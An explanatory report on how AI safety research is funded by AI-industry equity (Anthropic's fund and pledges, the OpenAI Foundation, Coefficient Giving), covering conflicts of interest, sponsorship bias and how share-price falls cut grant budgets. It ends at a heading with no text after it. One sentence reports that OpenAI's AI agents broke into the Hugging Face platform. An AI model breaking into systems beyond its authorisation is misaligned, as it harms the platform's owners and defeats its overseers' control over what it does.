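# AI safety funding that depends on AI industry wealth: conflicts of interest and boom-and-bust budgets

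## Who pays for AI safety work and how their money depends on AI companies

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One group might test whether a model will deceive the people who trained it or can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Another might draft rules on what a company must check before releasing a model. Much of the money comes from the companies that build the models, from their founders, staff and early investors, and from foundations that hold shares in those companies. A good part of it is equity-tied funding, meaning the amount depends on the value of shares in AI or technology companies.

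People worry that a fall in AI companies' share prices could empty the budgets of the groups that check the industry, and that those groups could drift towards conclusions that suit their funders. How serious each worry is depends a good deal on who the funder is.

### The payers, from the closest to the industry to the furthest

A company's own safety team depends most directly on the company's money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its safety research in-house because, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), such research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". The company pays the salaries, sets the agenda and decides what to publish.

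Companies also give grants to outside researchers. In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed $2 million to a scientific network that studies AI's effects on children, according to its announcement, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. The researchers work elsewhere, but OpenAI chose the research topic and the amount.

Some funders are foundations that hold AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads one of the foundation's three programmes, AI Resilience, which covers work on reducing AI's risks.

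Founders and staff can donate their own shares. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity and that the company adds shares to employees' stock donations. Roughly half the staff take part in donation matching. Nobody has promised that this money will go to AI safety, and global health and animal charities also hope to receive some of it.

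Early investors may give away their gains. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

Government funding depends least on AI companies' wealth. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and a planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, according to the British science department's budget plan, DSIT (2025). These amounts are not tied to any share price. The plan describes them as enough to maintain current operations, but they are flat in cash terms, so inflation will reduce their real value.

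### Why a pledge is not yet a budget

Rich donors usually fund research groups through a legal vehicle, and the choice of vehicle affects when the money arrives. A foundation is a charity that holds a pool of assets, often from one family or company, and makes grants from it. Its payout rate is the share of its assets that it gives away in a year. US tax law requires most private foundations, the kind with a narrow group of donors, to spend about 5% of the average value of their investments each year on grants and reasonable running costs. A private foundation with $2 billion in shares must therefore spend about $100 million a year, and if the shares halve in value, the legal minimum soon halves too.

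The rule does not apply to public charities, which draw on wider support, and foundations that mainly run their own programmes face a different spending test. Donor-advised funds are also exempt. These are charitable accounts whose donors take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later, with no yearly minimum. Anthropic works with providers of such accounts, so an employee could give shares away in 2027 and leave the money in the account for a decade. The rule does not cover ordinary companies either. Anthropic has chosen to set up its new Public Benefit Fund, to which it is committing 5% of its shares, as a wholly owned limited liability company. Anthropic says this lets it switch between forms of giving, and it also means that no charity law sets a minimum on what the fund gives each year.

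Another delay is the lockup, a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell their shares. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, as Pollard notes.

### How much the payers spend

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, is the most useful recent count. It is based on public information and a fair amount of guesswork.

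| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
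| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Four smaller funds | $19m | at least $10m | Various donors |

The 2025 column adds up to about $554 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, 56% of it from Coefficient. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but partly because of the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation, which has much closer ties to an AI company than Coefficient does. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also notes that the other big funders have been around for years, and that AI's new prominence has not yet persuaded many new donors to give.

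When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (Macroscopic's earlier name) among the investors. The four funders that draw on those investors gave about $475 million of the $554 million listed for 2025. Most of the listed money therefore came from funders with a past or present financial link to at least one leading AI company. The money did not necessarily come from Anthropic profits, and Moskovitz's fortune comes mostly from Facebook.

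The totals deserve some suspicion. Three figures for Coefficient Giving differ but can all be right, because they measure different things. The bulletin's $400 million adds up public grants from two of its funds. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in 2025 for technical safety research only.

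Timing is also a problem. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, but a commitment can cover several years of work. It committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that might resist it. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In a March 2026 letter, the CEO warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but a few months later the organisation was on course for more than $1 billion.

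Some of the bulletin's other figures are even less certain. The Longview figure is double the six-month growth in a running total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. The list also counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and it omits undisclosed grants.

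The table's largest omission is the companies' own safety teams, because the bulletin covers only grantmakers. Those teams' wages and computing bills may well exceed most entries in the table. Governments are also missing. The UK institute's £66 million would rank second in the 2025 column, but its £60 million would rank only fifth in the 2026 column because private funding has grown so fast.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

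Tuna and Moskovitz started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away the Facebook fortune. Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna explains in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple instead joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, to build a separate research and grantmaking project. The project was first called GiveWell Labs and then Open Philanthropy. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few others did, and was an independent organisation by 2017. Its first employee, Alexander Berger, is now its CEO. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to show that it now works for many donors.

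Most of Coefficient's funding still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. It will probably keep relying on the couple for its AI funding. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures that year. Anthropic's newly rich staff could reduce that reliance. In an interview with Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming their charity ("We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation") and says it has basically no idea how much these donors will bring.

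Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures "are currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and it asked others to correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slower than a smaller fund to see that better models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It also said that Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient's staff think outstanding, including grants to certain conservative policy groups, and that many leading grantees want no single funder to supply more than half their income but struggle to find the other half.

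The post is a fundraising appeal, so Coefficient had a reason to stress how much the field needs new donors, but the bulletin's numbers support its admission. How concentrated the field is depends on what counts as AI safety funding. The same post puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 would be between a fifth and two fifths of that total, far below the 72% that the bulletin's figures suggest for 2025. The climate comparison probably uses a broader definition of AI safety. Coefficient is the biggest donor on either count, but it can safely be said to provide most of the money only on the narrower one.

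### Swinging budgets and leaning findings

Whether AI safety budgets rise and fall with the AI industry is a separate question from whether safety findings favour the industry, though people often confuse the two. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The example is Redwood Research, which is funded largely by Coefficient's grants and which OpenAI brought in to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. If the argument is right, a crash could mean fewer such investigations, but this is not evidence either way about whether Redwood was lenient with OpenAI.

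In one hypothetical case, a foundation keeps its whole endowment in one AI company's shares and lets a panel of academics, who never meet the donor, choose the grants. If the shares lose half their value, half the projects may disappear, but the rest have no more reason than before to flatter the company. In another, an AI company pays a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its safety claims) a fixed $5 million a year out of revenue and keeps a veto over publication. A bad year on the stock market would hardly affect the evaluator's budget, but its published reports could be badly skewed.

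An unstable budget can also create a conflict of interest. A group whose next grant depends on one company's share price has some reason to withhold a finding that might lower that price. This incentive must be tiny for most studies, since few research papers move a share price. A funder with no shares may still have a competing interest. The British department that funds the AI Security Institute is also responsible for delivering the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and wants research to drive growth.

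Such ties are usually called a conflict of interest, which means that a person's or group's financial or personal ties could sway a judgement that others trust them to make impartially. A conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Karnofsky, for instance, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A former colleague of his at Coefficient who weighs a grant to one of Anthropic's critics may have a personal tie and still decide fairly. Sponsorship bias is an actual tendency of research to favour the interests of whoever paid for it, and showing it takes evidence about the research itself.

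### How money can tilt research

Funding can bias research before it starts by influencing which questions get studied. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated appeal from a grantmaking fund, argues that AI companies prefer topics that match their strengths, such as tests for dangerous capabilities in large current models, and neglect others, such as the theory of how to give an AI system the right goals. It cites a $10 million fund set up by an industry body, which was spent mainly on capability tests and deliberate attacks to expose a model's faults. The grantmaking fund wants donations for the neglected topics and gives no count of projects, so its claim is more an argument than a finding. Philanthropists also steer research. Coefficient's recruiting post describes "creative steering and reshaping" of the proposals its grantmakers receive. This kind of bias is hard to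 detect because every study can be honest while the field as a whole avoids awkward questions.

Money also affects who does the work. Coefficient's grantmakers look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. AI companies can offer safety researchers millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving, and a young researcher who hopes for such a job may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. But Transformer, an outlet that gets most of its funding from Coefficient, raises the possibility that many people at the watchdog groups already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. If so, that shared worldview is a confounder, because it could lead them to similar conclusions even without financial ties.

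Someone designing a study to test a model for dangerous abilities has to decide how many attempts to allow, whether to switch off the safeguards, how much expert help to give the model and what score counts as dangerous. The tester can defend either a cautious or a lenient choice on each of these, and consistently lenient choices will make almost any model look safe.

A sponsor may delay or bury results it dislikes, or the researchers may do so unprompted. Contracts can partly prevent this. Under OpenAI's $2 million grant for research on AI and child safety, the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Even with such terms, the company can still choose the topic and whom to fund next time.

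Wording is the last place where bias can enter. If a model gives dangerous help in three attempts out of a hundred, one summary may call this rare, while another may point out that an attacker can try a hundred times. Checking the data tables alone won't reveal this bias, so readers have to compare each paper's conclusions with its numbers.

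## What filings and pledges show about the size of the money

Grantmakers gave AI safety work roughly half a billion dollars in 2025. The shareholdings that could fund such work are worth hundreds of times that, mostly because Anthropic went public in November 2026 with very large charitable commitments attached. But very little of this stock is explicitly meant for AI safety, and hardly any of the holders must give by a set date.

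### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares into its Public Benefit Fund. On 30 June 2026, they made up 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes the figure from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US markets regulator before it lists.

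The fund's shares are Class N stock, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares the public buys, but no vote. They generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells to an outsider.

The fund has no vote at Anthropic, and because it is a wholly owned subsidiary, Anthropic decides what it does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, appointed most of Anthropic's directors. On other matters that go to shareholders, the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a special share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the listing document, concludes that the founders will largely run the company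 indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, the founders have the strongest say over the fund as well as over their own donations.

The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first trigger near $124.50. On the June share count, 2% is about 340 million shares, so at the trigger price the addition would lift the fund from $105 billion to nearly $148 billion. The shares came within 33 cents of the trigger on 4 December 2026, when they touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the market's opening, according to a Chinese market bulletin, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

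If the price reached the trigger, the board could approve a transfer of shares but would not have to. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and milestones. It will need to settle whether reaching a price only momentarily counts, and whether the next step comes at $166 (a further rise of half the baseline) or near $187 (50% above $124.50).

Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it has not announced a timetable for distributions.

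### Staff donations and the company's match

Anthropic matches staff pledges of shares to charity three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. When a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares, charity receives 40,000, worth $4.8 million at $120 a share.

TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that this would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of around $95. That is an average of 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. To produce that average, about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the three-for-one terms, whose pledges, with the match, would make up almost four fifths of the combined $76 billion. The causes that Anthropic's early employees favour therefore matter a great deal. According to Olson, the founders and some employees have close ties to effective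 altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. Its donors have long supported AI safety, but also global health and animal welfare, and the matching scheme does not favour any of these causes over the others.

Anthropic pays the match in stock, so it does not compete with salaries or computing bills for cash, but it leaves every other shareholder with a slightly smaller share of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this giving appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

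Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Even then, many of the shares may go into donor-advised funds and stay there. Adam Nash runs Daffy, a firm that provides these accounts to Anthropic staff. He told Pollard that people in AI are already giving and will give faster than earlier generations. Nash may be right, but Daffy gains when a donor opens an account, whether or not a charity receives the money soon.

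### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.69 billion in total (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion of those shares. It is the largest of Anthropic's charitable promises but the weakest. The S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

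The founders also have the longest lockup, up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. They may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days, and the rest could be released early, after the results for the third quarter of 2027.

Founders often hold on to stock to keep voting control, but Anthropic's co-founders could give away nearly all of their Class A shares without losing their say. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a co-founder who keeps just 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing can still help decide how to cast the controlling 50.1% of votes.

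The founders' stated aims are only partly about AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned about AI's risks in the January 2026 essay where he set out the pledge, but he justified the pledge mainly by the danger that AI will concentrate wealth. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children.

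### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's fund, its staff and its founders have all promised stock, so the dollar value of their promises changes with the share price. The table shows what each block of shares would be worth at four prices. The staff column assumes about 800 million shares, the number implied by TechCrunch's estimate.

| Share price | Date | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and matches | Founders' 80% |
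|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 | Low in the last week of November 2026 | $63bn | $59bn | $100bn |
| $83 | Offer price, 18 November | $70bn | $66bn | $112bn |
| $87.64 | Close, 23 November | $74bn | $70bn | $119bn |
| About $120 | 3 December | $102bn | $96bn | $162bn |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the December price of $119.68. Within about a week, the fund gained about $39 billion on paper without receiving any more shares. Each $1 move in the share price changes the fund's value by $847 million, about one and a half times what the main AI safety grantmakers gave in all of 2025.

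These totals overstate what charities could raise quickly. The fund, the staff scheme and the founders' pledge cover about 3 billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. Selling that many quickly would probably push the price down sharply.

The value of the founders' pledge had already grown in the same way before trading began. Sataua valued it at $79 billion in October, using the last private funding price of about $59 a share, and it was worth $112 billion by the November listing. The founders' promise of 80% has stayed the same, so headlines about larger or smaller pledges have mostly reflected the share price.

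### How little Anthropic has earmarked for safety

Anthropic does not name AI safety research among the uses for the Public Benefit Fund. The company suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house, along with its biomedical work and its discounts for nonprofits.

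The fund's value therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic pays for its safety research from its own budget, which looks secure for now, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand. But that budget doesn't fund outside groups that hope for grants.

Anthropic's recent cash commitments to outsiders show similar priorities. Canelakes lists these:

- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market
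- $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI
- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, through 2027
- $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards

Public First Action is the only recipient clearly doing AI safety work, if campaigning counts as policy work. It received $40 million, about 9% of the $440 million total. Anthropic made that gift outside the fund, and the fund probably couldn't make a similar one because Anthropic bans using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

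Still, if Anthropic spent 1% of the fund each year on outside safety research, it would provide about $1 billion a year at $120 a share, nearly twice what the grantmakers gave in 2025. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and a safety group would be unwise to budget for one.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is an example of how slowly wealth held as equity can turn into grants. At the end of 2025 it had about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's for-profit business and another $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or around 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. The money went to more than 200 organisations, so the average recipient got about $200,000 at most.

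The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation took its present form only in October 2025, so it had less than three months to start spending from its new position. Its wealth was also hard to spend because OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so the foundation could not simply sell shares on an exchange. For the same reason, the $167 billion is a valuation and not a market price. Olson put the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2026, about $10 billion below the figure for the equity at the end of 2025, even though OpenAI's revenue had grown in between.

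Very little of the $41 million can have gone to AI safety, since the *AI safety funder bulletin* recorded no safety grants from the foundation that year. The $250 million that the bulletin forecasts for 2026 would be only 0.15% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025, and the planned $1 billion across all causes would be 0.6%.

The OpenAI Foundation divides its attention between AI Resilience, its programme closest to safety, and programmes on curing diseases and on civil society. Between mid-August and late September 2026, it announced four initiatives on its website: AI for charities and community groups, forecasting for small farmers, public data for health research and voice technology. In September it also appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board. His appointment might well shift money towards safety, but the foundation has not attached a budget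 to it.

According to Faisal, Anthropic describes its own fund as roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation. Each holds an enormous stake in one AI company, but the foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, whereas Anthropic owns its fund outright. In principle, the foundation could sell shares or fund unwelcome research even if OpenAI's managers objected, while Anthropic's fund could do neither without Anthropic's agreement.

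### The early investors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna already supply most of the grant money for AI safety, so their Anthropic stake may matter more to the field than either company's charitable arm. The size of the stake is not public, but The New York Times put its value at billions of dollars on 19 November 2026. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of the article. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit that received the shares in early 2025. Its annual tax return would be public and may well show the shares, but the return is hard to find without the nonprofit's name.

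The word "billions" could describe Anthropic stakes of very different sizes. A tenth of 1% of the company is about 17 million shares, worth $2 billion at $120 each. A 0.4% stake would be worth about $8 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

The transfer does not protect the charitable money from a fall in Anthropic's share price. If the nonprofit still has the stock and faces the same lockup as most holders, it has had to keep its shares through every price change since the listing. It may also have sold some shares privately before then. No one has said how much of the money will go to AI safety, although the couple's record suggests that a good part of it could. Moskovitz, who once had a non-voting seat on Anthropic's board, now says that the company and its rivals should slow down, an unusual position for an investor to take on the day of a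 listing.

Even less is known about Jaan Tallinn's holdings. Later investors' money has diluted the stakes of those who, like Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021. In American listing documents, companies generally have to name only directors, top executives, anyone who sells in the offering and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. An investor could own 1% of Anthropic, worth about $20 billion at $120 a share, without being named. Tallinn's stake is also hard to estimate from Tallinn's grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, expected to give slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, although Anthropic's value soared.

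### Forecasts of new giving

In the best-known forecast, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She published it in a May 2026 blog post, and Pollard calls it "napkin math". The headline of Smith's interview with Coefficient's chief executive has a similar figure, $40 billion. These are projections, and nobody has promised sums on that scale. Ransohoff worked from the valuations of leading American AI companies and what their owners intend to give, so her forecast assumes that the valuations last and that the owners give as they intend. It also predates Anthropic's fund and listing.

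The later figures allow a rough check of the forecast. At $120 a share, Anthropic's fund, the staff scheme and the founders' pledge are worth about $360 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion brings the total to about $527 billion. Giving away $37 billion a year would take 7% of that total, or almost 9% if Anthropic's shares are valued at the $83 offer price. The forecast is not absurd, but these donors would have to give well above the 5% minimum for private foundations, which does not even apply to most of this money. The forecast is more plausible for 2028 than for 2027, because the founders will be under lockup for most of 2027.

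Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they believe the technology's dangers and promise are both extreme. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, is more worried about finding good things to fund, which takes people and time.

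Some organisations are already preparing for the forecast windfall, most of which may go to causes other than AI. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health, to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, found investors to help expand its supply of phones.

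AI safety's share of any windfall is the least certain of these numbers. If the field received 5% of $37 billion, it would gain $1.85 billion a year, about as much as the main grantmakers expected to give in 2026. At 1%, it would gain $370 million a year, less than Coefficient alone gave the field in 2025.

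## How a fall in share prices reaches a grant budget

The hoped-for windfall depends on AI valuations lasting. If share prices fall, grant budgets will too, though rarely by the same percentage or in the same year. The size of the cut depends on what else the funder owns and how it sets its budget. A group that relies on the funder's grants may lose a much larger share of its money than the funder does, or may lose nothing.

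### A fixed payout rate

The simplest spending rule keeps the payout rate the same every year:

budget = payout rate × assets

A hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, with $6 billion in AI shares and $4 billion in other investments. At a payout rate of 5%, it gives away $500 million a year. If AI shares fall by 70% and its other investments hold their value, the AI holding shrinks to $1.8 billion, total assets to $5.8 billion and the annual budget to $290 million, a cut of 42%. Such a fall would be severe but not outlandish, since the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell by 60% in 2022, as Todd (2024) points out in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*.

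The 42% is the 70% fall multiplied by the 60% of the portfolio in AI shares. The payout rate doesn't affect it, so a foundation that gave away 10% a year would lose the same fraction of a bigger budget. A funder with a fifth of its money in AI shares would lose 14%. Recovery could take a while, because shares that have lost 70% must more than triple to regain their earlier price.

### Smoothing the budget

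Universities have a similar problem with their endowments, which pay for salaries and scholarships that are hard to cut in a bad year. Some use a smoothing rule, which mixes last year's budget with a share of current assets:

budget = λ × last year's budget + (1 − λ) × payout rate × assets

Here λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula gives a fixed payout rate, and the closer λ gets to 1, the more slowly the budget follows the market. Stanford introduced this kind of rule, according to Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) in *Endowment Spending Rules*, and people often call it the Stanford or Yale rule.

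With λ at 0.8, the foundation's first budget after the crash is 0.8 × $500 million plus 0.2 × $290 million, or $458 million. The next is $424 million. Each year the budget closes a fifth of the remaining gap to $290 million, so it takes about three years to get halfway.

Averaging past asset values is more common. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026) covers 270 universities, museums and other institutions. Three quarters of them spend a percentage of their assets' market value, usually averaged over three years. Another 15% use a smoothing rule like the one above, mostly with λ at 0.7. The survey left out foundations because the law affects how much they spend, so it suggests rules AI safety funders could use but doesn't show which ones they do use.

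The table shows the example foundation's budget in millions of dollars under four rules. It assumes that after the crash, investment returns replace whatever the foundation spends, so assets stay at $5.8 billion.

| Rule | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 500 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 5% of three-year average | 500 | 430 | 360 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
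| Smoothing, λ = 0.8 | 500 | 458 | 424 | 398 | 376 | 359 |
| Smoothing with Yale's delay and cap | 500 | 500 | 377 | 360 | 346 | 335 |

Smoothing gives grantees time to adjust, but it uses up the foundation's money faster. A budget of $458 million is 7.9% of $5.8 billion, and few portfolios reliably earn that every year. If the assets earn nothing, the payout rate stays close to 8% for all five years and the foundation ends up with $3.9 billion, compared with $4.5 billion at a fixed 5% payout. Cambridge Associates warns of a similar danger in rules that raise spending by a set percentage or by inflation each year. All 17 institutions in its survey with such a rule also set upper and lower spending limits tied to market value.

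Yale also limits its spending. Its financial report for 2024–25 describes a λ of 0.8 and a target rate of 5.25%, applied to the endowment's value at the start of the previous year. Spending must also stay between 4% and 6.5% of that earlier value, after an adjustment for inflation. The last row of the table applies the delay and the 6.5% cap to the example, keeping the 5% rate. The budget stays the same for a year. Then the formula gives $458 million, but the cap is $377 million, so the budget drops by a quarter at once. A grantee who knew only the smoothing formula would have expected an 8% cut.

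The rule also slows increases. A 40% investment return in the 2021 financial year was still pushing up Yale's spending in 2025. This matters for a foundation that holds AI shares, because a crash may well follow a boom. Suppose the example foundation's AI shares double and then fall by 70%. With a fixed 5% rate, its budget goes from $500 million to $800 million and then to $380 million. With smoothing, it goes from $500 million to $560 million and then to $524 million. Grantees miss the extra $240 million in the boom year, but they also don't hire people they must lay off a year later.

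Institutions can change these rules. Avery and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only half of the institutions kept the same rule from 2003 to 2011. Living donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna have even more freedom. They could keep giving at the old level throughout a slump, or cut back before any formula required it.

### Selling shares or holding cash beforehand

If the foundation had sold half its AI shares before the crash and put the proceeds in investments that held their value, it would have $7.9 billion left. A fixed 5% rate would give it a budget of $395 million, so the cut would be 21% instead of 42%. With smoothing, the budget would be $479 million in the first year and $462 million in the second.

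The first calculation optimistically assumes that everything else holds its value. Todd expects that an AI crash would most likely coincide with falls in other shares and in speculative investments such as cryptocurrency. If the foundation's other investments lose 30% in the same crash, its fixed-rate budget drops to $230 million if it keeps all its AI shares. Selling half of them beforehand would raise that to $290 million if the foundation put the money into ordinary shares, or $335 million if it held cash. Swapping AI shares for a general stock market fund therefore gives less protection than the first calculation suggests, especially when AI companies make up a large part of the fund.

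Selling also has a cost if the boom continues. If AI shares double, the foundation that kept them all can spend $800 million a year, while the one that sold half can spend $650 million. Many holders of Anthropic shares cannot sell until their lockup ends.

A cash reserve is a smaller step. Suppose the foundation sells $1 billion of AI shares and keeps the money, which equals two years' budget, in cash. After the crash it still has the $1 billion, plus $5.5 billion in investments. It can pay for two years of grants without selling anything at low prices. If prices haven't recovered by then, 5% of its investments is only $275 million, and the budget falls by 45% at once.

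The reserve would last longer if the foundation used it only to cover the shortfall. Taking $275 million a year from investments and $225 million from cash would keep the budget at $500 million for more than four years, if the investments earned about 5% a year. The foundation could also draw less cash each year, so that the budget fell gradually. The reserve can delay or spread out cuts, but it does little to restore the lost wealth, so it works best when the slump is short.

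### Why a grantee can lose more than its funder

A funder can't cut all its grants evenly, because it has already promised some of the money. Suppose that $300 million of the foundation's $500 million goes on instalments of multi-year grants, $150 million on renewing one-year grants and $50 million on groups it has never funded. With smoothing, it must cut $42 million in the first year. Refusing to renew a grant may close a working organisation, whereas turning down a new group usually doesn't put anyone out of work, so a grantmaker will probably cut grants to new groups first. Those grants would fall by 84%, from $50 million to $8 million, although the whole budget fell by only 8%.

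At a fixed rate, the budget of $290 million wouldn't cover the promised instalments. The foundation would have to draw on its capital to pay them, and every renewal and new grant would be at risk. Long grants benefit the groups that have them but shift the whole of a cut onto other groups.

A research group that spends $10 million a year and gets $8 million of it from this foundation as a one-year grant would lose 80% of its income if the foundation didn't renew. If the group had signed a three-year grant just before the crash, it would lose nothing until the grant ran out. Redwood Research has a two-year commitment from Coefficient Giving that would carry it through a short slump, but the whole sum might come up for renewal at once.

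A second funder protects a group from a crash only if its money comes from a different source, and Coefficient's fellow donors often have AI or technology wealth too. Having five funders who all hold Anthropic shares may protect a group if one grantmaker changes its mind, but it does little to protect it from a crash. Government grants, donors with unrelated fortunes, and a reserve covering a year's running costs are worth more to such a group than their size suggests.

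Todd also expects a crash to damage the field indirectly. People who have warned loudly about AI could look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and politicians might feel less urgency about new rules. Project closures would hurt morale. These effects could make it harder to replace the lost grants, just when many groups would be looking for new donors.

### The case for keeping the shares

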